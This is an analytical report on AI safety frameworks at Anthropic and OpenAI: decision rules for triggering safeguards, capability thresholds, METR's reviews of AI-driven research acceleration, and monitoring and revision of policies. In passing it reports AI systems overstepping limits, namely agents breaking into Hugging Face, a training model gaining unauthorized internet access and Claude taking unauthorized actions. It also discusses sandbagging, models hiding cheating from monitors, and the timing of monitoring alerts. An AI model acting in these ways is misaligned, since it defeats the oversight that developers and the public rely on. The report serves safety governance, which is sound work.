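Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same gap. He expects transformative abilities in that range but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The forecast would be hard to prove wrong, since almost any impressive new skill would seem to confirm it. OpenAI could make it more useful to safety teams by choosing a set of dangerous tasks now, publishing the scores it expects at 0.70, and comparing them with the actual scores when a model reaches that level.

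## Placing the trigger and judging whether it has been reached

Tests and forecasts usually give a developer only a probability that a model has reached a threshold. The developer has to decide how high that probability must be to require safeguards, and somebody has to judge whether it is that high.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for decisions of this kind. A farmer who can save a $10,000 crop from frost by spending $500 should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5%, because $500 is 5% of $10,000. For an AI model, let *C* be the cost of a safeguard and *L* the expected loss it averts if the model really has reached the threshold. The developer should act when the probability *p* that the model has reached it satisfies

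*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a model above the threshold would do $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $100 million would halve it. The safeguard would avert $50 billion of damage, so *C*/*L*, the ratio of its cost to the loss it averts, is 0.2%. The developer should use the safeguard if the chance that the model has reached the threshold is greater than 1 in 500.

Few people would object to the arithmetic, but they can disagree enormously about both inputs. The loss must be averaged over everything that might happen once a model has the skill, including the chance that nobody uses it in an attack. If a model above the threshold has a 1% chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster, the average loss is $1 billion. The safeguard then averts $500 million, and the developer should wait to apply it until the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 20%. The average loss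 depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success, which capability tests can't measure.

The cost is disputed because engineers' salaries may be the smallest part of it. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will also block some questions from vaccine researchers, and a delayed release postpones whatever good the model would do. Someone who counts all of this might put the cost at $10 billion instead of $100 million.

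| Cost of the safeguard | Average loss if the model is above the threshold | Share of the loss averted | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 billion | 50% | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 20% |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 50% | 20% |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | Never |

In the last row the safeguard averts no more than it costs, so the developer should look for a better one.

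The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the company paid the full cost of the safeguard in the first row but bore only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguard would save it $2.5 billion. Adopting it would then be worthwhile for the company only once the probability reached 4%, twenty times the threshold for society as a whole. This is a good reason to let someone other than the company set the trigger, or to make the company liable for more of the damage.

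The rule doesn't work if losses are unlimited. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, the trigger falls to zero, and every model would need every available safeguard, however weak the model. With finite losses, the rule is most useful when a developer applies it to each safeguard separately. Cheap monitoring may be worthwhile at a probability of 1%, while a year's pause may be worthwhile only at a much higher probability.

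### Alert thresholds and safety margins

A developer that needs months to build a safeguard has to apply the rule to the model it will have when the safeguard is ready. For the developer that tested quarterly and needed six months, this put the alert threshold for a 40-hour task at 8.4 hours. That margin covers only growth in capability, not error in the test. If the testers suspect that a determined user could get the model to complete tasks twice as long as they could, they should halve the alert threshold to 4.2 hours.

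A threshold stated as a task length is easy to halve, but many thresholds are stated in words, and nobody can say what half of "significant help" to a novice would be. A developer can instead test for a precursor, an easier skill that a model would need first. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an otherwise severe critique, Collman, Rogero and Brewer credit Anthropic's March 2025 policy for its emphasis on precursors. The developer then has to guess how long a model takes to get from the precursor to the dangerous skill, so this approach depends on the accuracy of the developer's forecasts.

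Wider margins cause more false alarms. A false alarm is a minor problem if the alert threshold starts a slower, more realistic test, but a serious one if it delays a release. A developer that attaches burdensome measures to an alert threshold therefore has a reason to set it too high.

### Proving danger or ruling it out

A company can wait to act until it has proof that a model has reached a threshold, or it can act unless it can rule this out. Anthropic's March 2025 policy took the second approach, requiring the company to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

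Under the decision rule, waiting until danger is 95% certain is right only if the safeguard costs nearly as much as the loss it averts. If the loss is twenty times the cost, it is right to act whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. For catastrophes and moderately priced safeguards, ruling danger out is therefore usually a better standard than confirming it.

It requires a very good test, though. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models have a dangerous skill, and a test catches 95% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 27.5 models, about a third of which are dangerous, and passes 72.5, of which 0.5, or about 0.7%, are dangerous. That is more than three times the 0.2% trigger in the first example, so the developer should put the $100 million safeguard even on models that pass.

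The test would have to flag about 98.6% of dangerous models to bring the risk from a passing model below 0.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 200 dangerous models in a row without a miss, and no developer has that many to test. Tests are more useful for deciding on expensive safeguards. With the $10 billion safeguard and its trigger of 20%, the developer should protect the flagged models and release the others without it.

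### Levels declared as a precaution

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that a model had reached a threshold or might have done so.

| Date | Model | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, biological and other unconventional weapons | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical weapons | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyberattacks | Precaution |
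| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyberattacks | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyberattacks | OpenAI determined that the model had reached it |
| 10 November 2026 | No single model | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Expected progress |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, the company had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, did not need them.

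The evidence was worrying but inconclusive. Opus 4's system card, Anthropic's document on the model's tests and safety, describes a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Jared Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to make something like Covid-19 or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the interview.

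Anthropic was more confident about the next level and announced that it had "ruled out" a need for ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning of it. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. These were general descriptions without the promised tests, so an outsider couldn't tell which result would have led Anthropic to conclude that it couldn't rule out ASL-4.

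OpenAI used the same approach two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack, but could not rule it out.

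All three precautions are easy to defend under the decision rule. But neither company gave a probability in its announcement, so readers can't tell whether it had a 2% or a 60% chance in mind. Precautionary ratings also make it harder to learn from experience. If a model rated High never contributes to an attack, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have had the skill.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

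On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's results in preliminary programming and cybersecurity tests were strong enough that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but continued testing the model. OpenAI also planned for government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate it before release.

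Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company had separated its provisional response from its final judgement. It took reversible security measures on suspicion and waited for more evidence before giving the formal rating.

Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range was also evidence for a Critical rating. But OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many well-defended systems or new kinds of attack, and success on one simulated network with no human defenders can't show that a model meets either condition.

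OpenAI's cyber rating went from a precautionary High to a declared Critical in just under seven months. A developer that waited until High to start building its safeguards for Critical, and needed six months to build them, would have had less than a month to spare.

### A threshold for the pace of research

The most detailed public argument so far about whether a company has reached its own threshold concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Zinner explains that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace at which models improve doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace.

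A doubling in pace does not by itself reach the threshold. Anthropic has to compare the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring even greater acceleration. METR calls this an early warning threshold, which is apt because the larger danger is the acceleration that might come next.

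Anthropic does not appear close to replacing its researchers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

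The pace of progress was a much closer call. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which also updated the threshold, Anthropic put the acceleration shown by leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". The report covered models up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), these included Model 2, which seemed more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic did not plan to release.

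Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

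At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes about 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, 11 days less than it would make at twice the old pace. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to 2. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

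### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR received test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

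The most important public figure is METR's estimate that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the figure at about 1.7, and that newer unreleased models raised it. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR dated each unreleased model from when most employees could use it.

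If the uncertainty within the interval is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and that METR found most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic had also been fairly slow just before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

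METR therefore used the index as one piece of evidence among several. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Research also involves choosing what to work on, and gains on graded tasks may not carry over to it.

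Faster progress due to hiring would not meet the threshold, so the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. Staff interviews point in that direction, though one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

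Employees also reported, in informal Slack polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight, but they are consistent with the lower figure for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the remaining 45%, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, a project takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half, of the original time, so the pace roughly doubles.

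### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

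One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling, and the prospectus was about the direction of the whole company rather than one model.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reached a similar conclusion after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her view doesn't conflict with her colleagues' doubts about July, because the assessment described October.

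It is sensible to base the decision on expectation, because researchers have to build a faster-improving model before the improvement appears on a chart, and Anthropic had just admitted that it missed one acceleration until it was over. The decision rule also makes the dispute over 1.97 seem largely irrelevant. With around a 40% chance that the pace had doubled, most of the safeguards in the table would have been worth adopting well before November, provided the policy's other conditions were also likely to hold.

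But outsiders can check a forecast only if they know what it is. In the prospectus, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so someone who followed only those pages would not have learned of the decision.

### Whether the frameworks claim too much

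Collman and colleagues published their critique through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, in a series whose authors speak for themselves. They examined five developers' frameworks, the newest from March 2025. They mainly object that companies write as though they knew what their models could do. Google DeepMind, for example, described its response to models that "pose" severe risks, when it could only respond to models that it *assessed* as posing them.

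A company that treats a test score as an upper limit on a model's skill makes no allowance for false negatives, where a dangerous model passes the test. Collman and colleagues found no framework that dealt with these adequately. They expect the problem to get worse because a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests might therefore stop working just when a model's skill increases suddenly.

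Collman and colleagues also criticise the frameworks for covering only dangers that somebody has listed. Anthropic's policy called for a compelling case that the company had not overlooked any threat with substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that companies should assign more uncertainty to a poorly understood danger rather than omit it. They want companies to estimate the probability of catastrophe from every source, including unknown ones, and to stop when the total risk exceeds the expected benefits. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would halt.

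Developers can partly answer the worry about false negatives by pointing to their precautionary ratings. When tests of Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were inconclusive, Anthropic and OpenAI assumed that the models might be dangerous and added safeguards, rather than treating the results as evidence of safety.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had also anticipated such criticism. He compares early commitments to the first rough version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He argues that careful research could take decades to produce a mature method, and that AI is moving too quickly to wait for it. He therefore expects early frameworks to lack thorough justification, and suggests that critics ask how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

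These replies answer only part of the criticism. A precaution helps when a result comes close to the threshold, but not when a model hides its skill or when no test exists for the danger. Anthropic's claim to have ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 is the sort of claim the critics object to, and applying ASL-3 as a precaution doesn't support it. Karnofsky's method relies on companies learning from mistakes, but some of those mistakes would be catastrophes.

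The critics are most persuasive when they ask for probabilities. Axios reported that in August, after the summer's security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The change is informative, but one reader may take "low" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. If the trigger were 0.2%, they would make opposite decisions. Dangers that nobody has thought of are much harder to quantify, and any estimate would be little more than a guess, but it would still show what a company was assuming when it went ahead.

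### Who checks the judgement

The value of an outside review depends heavily on its terms, as METR's experience shows. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) let METR see all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing it was appropriate. For the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR additional private material. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was "very low", but concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported that rating. If a reviewer reports only whether it agrees with a conclusion, readers can easily miss that the argument for it is weak.

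*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. For the November study, Anthropic gave METR far more access. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them.

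Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. He also called the details commercially sensitive.

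The argument about a roadmap is serious for training methods but weaker for figures that show only how fast a company is moving. The commercial argument would justify hiding almost anything. Other developers have been more open on some points. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* complains that it cannot include Anthropic in its comparison because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how AI performs in its own research.

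METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even people who saw all the evidence found it difficult to judge. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, the METR team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. A second group could examine the same evidence in confidence, much as separate space agencies each assess an asteroid's orbit. The public would then at least learn whether both groups reached the same conclusion.

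Other possible checks are less developed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. The report did include Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, but Claude was also the subject of that assessment. In his article on METR's findings, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

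Reviews also have to arrive in time. METR's verdict on the July models appeared 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. According to The Indian Express, it had also finished training two more models by then.

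## Attaching responses to levels and revising them

Once a company accepts that a model has reached a threshold, its framework should specify the response. Most responses combine security against theft of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), limits on who may use the model, monitoring of what it does, and a pause in training or release.

Security deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a thief can run a stolen model without the company's filters or monitoring. Suppose filters prevent 99% of the harm a model would otherwise do, but there is a 10% chance that someone steals it and does all of that harm. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9% of what it would be without safeguards. Improving the filters to 99.9% lowers this only to 10.1%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 6%.

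### What the levels require

The table covers OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 as it stood in May 2025, and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Level | Security | Access | Monitoring | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Controls that meet a written standard | Safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model | One of several safeguards the company can choose | No release until the safeguards are sufficient |
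| OpenAI, Critical | No standard written in advance | Safeguards during development, even if no release is planned | No standard written in advance | Halt development until the company has specified a standard |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Protection against criminal groups and most other non-state thieves | Filters on weapons questions, with exemptions for vetted users | Automatic checks during use, reviews afterwards | Pause or delay training if capabilities outrun safeguards |
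| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | A recommended level for each danger, on a scale from the research organisation RAND | Measures chosen for each model | Measures chosen for each model | No general release until an internal body approves the case for safety |

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, differ mainly in when protection has to begin. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model rated High for cyberattacks also needs protection against misalignment before employees use it on a large scale. These requirements did not clearly cover a High model that was still being tested, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

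Ordering a halt at Critical is reasonable while nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. But because the cells for Critical are empty, the company writes its strictest rules when it already has the model and has the most to gain from lenient ones.

Other companies are often vaguer about stopping. Many frameworks say only that the developer "may consider" a pause, or will take one "as appropriate", and leave unclear who makes the final decision.

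### Astra under a Critical rating

OpenAI had to fill in those empty cells in August 2026, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that a model might exploit. It adds that many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better protected systems, with safety research given priority. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

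OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Small programs called classifiers check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

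A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the hour would therefore be spent on detection and judgement. An hour is less than the roughly five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed to solve AISI's hardest range, but it is long enough to copy a password file.

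Pausing by default is a good rule, because staff don't have to prove that an alert is real before they act. How disruptive it is depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day, of which ten contain a serious violation, and the classifiers catch 90% of violations but also flag 0.1% of harmless sessions. Staff would then receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. That is one alert every 86 seconds, too many for any team to investigate properly. If the automated investigators dismiss 99% of the false alerts and keep 90% of the real ones, staff receive about eight real alerts and ten false ones. They can investigate that many, but about two violations a day are missed.

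The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that computing costs $1 billion a year, monitoring adds $200 million. Under the decision rule for safeguards, the monitoring would break even if it halved a 1% yearly chance of a $40 billion accident.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. The general version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This let many more people use the rest of the model, and it makes sense if the refusals hold. But refusals are difficult to design for computer security, because a defender looking for a flaw to repair asks much the same questions as an attacker looking for one to exploit.

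The controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. IT Home reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards in time. So a Critical rating has led OpenAI to refuse some releases and allow others, but outsiders can't yet use a published standard to predict its decision.

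### Two revisions at OpenAI

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model after applying safeguards and could release it only if that rating was Medium or lower. Under the April 2025 version, the company rates the model's capabilities and judges the safeguards separately, so a model with a High capability stays High however good its filters are. This separation is clearer, since a filter doesn't change what the model can do for someone who steals it.

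*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review written at the time, also found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and the reviewer concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI did add Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and assesses the remaining risk before it recommends a release.

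The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that critics also objected to a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These are real restrictions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their requirements.

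On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite. Constantin reports that OpenAI explained that most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the announcement, OpenAI also revealed that it had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so had not been running monitoring on it. A graded system can easily fail this way, because underrating a model removes the safeguards that would have limited the damage from the mistake. Some basic monitoring should therefore apply to every new model, whatever its rating.

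OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. On 29 September it issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, and OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The November account of its safety reviews covers more stages, but it describes the company's practice and doesn't replace the framework. OpenAI has therefore gone more than three months with published rules that it considers out of date.

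Accounts also differ on who applies the response levels. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Firstpost reported that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed that requirement.

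The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now on the industry list. Anthropic itself promises a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. It would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace of AI development. A single company also probably can't achieve some of the security that the highest levels would need, such as protection against the most capable governments.

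Whether one company's pause reduces the overall risk of catastrophe depends on how its competitors react, and nobody has good evidence about that. Suppose four companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9%. If one company pauses and the others' risks stay the same, this falls to 3.0%. But if the paused company's customers move to a competitor that grows too quickly and doubles its own risk to 2%, the total returns to about 3.9%.

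Anthropic has since paused some of its work. After its models' break-ins, it suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company did not need the pledge to stop, but outsiders lost a standard they could cite in objecting if it carried on.

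### Learning from experience or moving the line

Karnofsky defends this kind of revision, likening safety frameworks to the first rough version of a product. Companies often marked their early commitments as preliminary. Holding them to every word would put them at a disadvantage to companies that wrote nothing down.

Some revisions show that developers have learned from experience. OpenAI stopped lowering models' ratings to account for their filters. Anthropic found that it could not apply the word "significantly" in its weapons thresholds as written, and a promise that can't be applied offers no protection. Voluntary rules can also serve as trials for legislation. A legislature can more easily require a safeguard that most developers already use, even if none of them had promised to keep it permanently.

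The case against these changes rests on their timing and direction. Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. By then, Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete found that the main version history did not mention this removal, which was visible only in a marked-up PDF linked from that page. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

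A commitment written in advance is supposed to bind a company even when keeping it hurts the business. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made its pledge in 2023, so it could have argued then that stopping while others continued would achieve little. Its October 2024 policy had a narrower exception for that case, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. By 2026 the company had learned that neither governments nor competitors had followed its example as it had hoped. This was new information, but it doesn't explain why the duty had to disappear instead of becoming weaker. The argument about security against governments is better, because nobody can keep a promise that is not technically achievable.

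Companies could make it easier to tell whether they are loosening a rule because they have learned something or because they want to release a finished model. They could apply the looser rule only to models whose training starts at least 90 days after the revision, unless an outside reviewer agrees to an earlier date. A company would then gain nothing by loosening a rule to release a finished model, and the delay would do little harm to one that had learned something.

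### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

Both companies now argue that some responses have to be collective. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations.

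The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It is a sensible place to start because testers can measure it before anything goes wrong, for example by having a model secretly break a rule in 1,000 trials and counting how often the monitor notices.

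But a developer can raise a model's monitorability score in a harmful way. If the developer penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore advise against letting automated graders see the reasoning at all. A common limit would put companies under pressure to raise their scores, because a good score would let them build a stronger model, so somebody would have to check how they had obtained it.

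OpenAI has not proposed who that should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit or any penalty either. Until someone specifies these, a company can support the proposal without changing its plans. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and gives its September pause as an example.

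### Anthropic's proposals and its training delay

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined five principles for legislation and the steps his company was taking towards them. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the details.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic has done |
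|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training and internal use as well as release; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or approved outsiders; power to block release, training or internal use | Gives outside organisations access for reviews |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with access close to an employee's | Has begun working with them |
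| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Safety and security standards that rise with capability; power to stop models that don't meet them | Has delayed pretraining of its next model |

The waiting period limits how many times a year AI can help build a better version of itself. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the best performance so far, and those models may still do safety and security research during the wait. As long as each generation takes months to build, a 14-day wait will hardly slow progress, but it will give researchers two weeks to study a new model. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to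 put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, while smaller research runs continued. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

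This is much like what the dropped pledge would have required if Anthropic had judged its safeguards inadequate. But the company chose the date itself, and the reports give no measurable standard that its security must meet by January.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they would bind a reluctant company. Major developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also thinks that evaluators have not received the same full access as employees, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei's answer to the first point would be the power to block a model, which is the most important part of his proposal and has no equivalent in OpenAI's.

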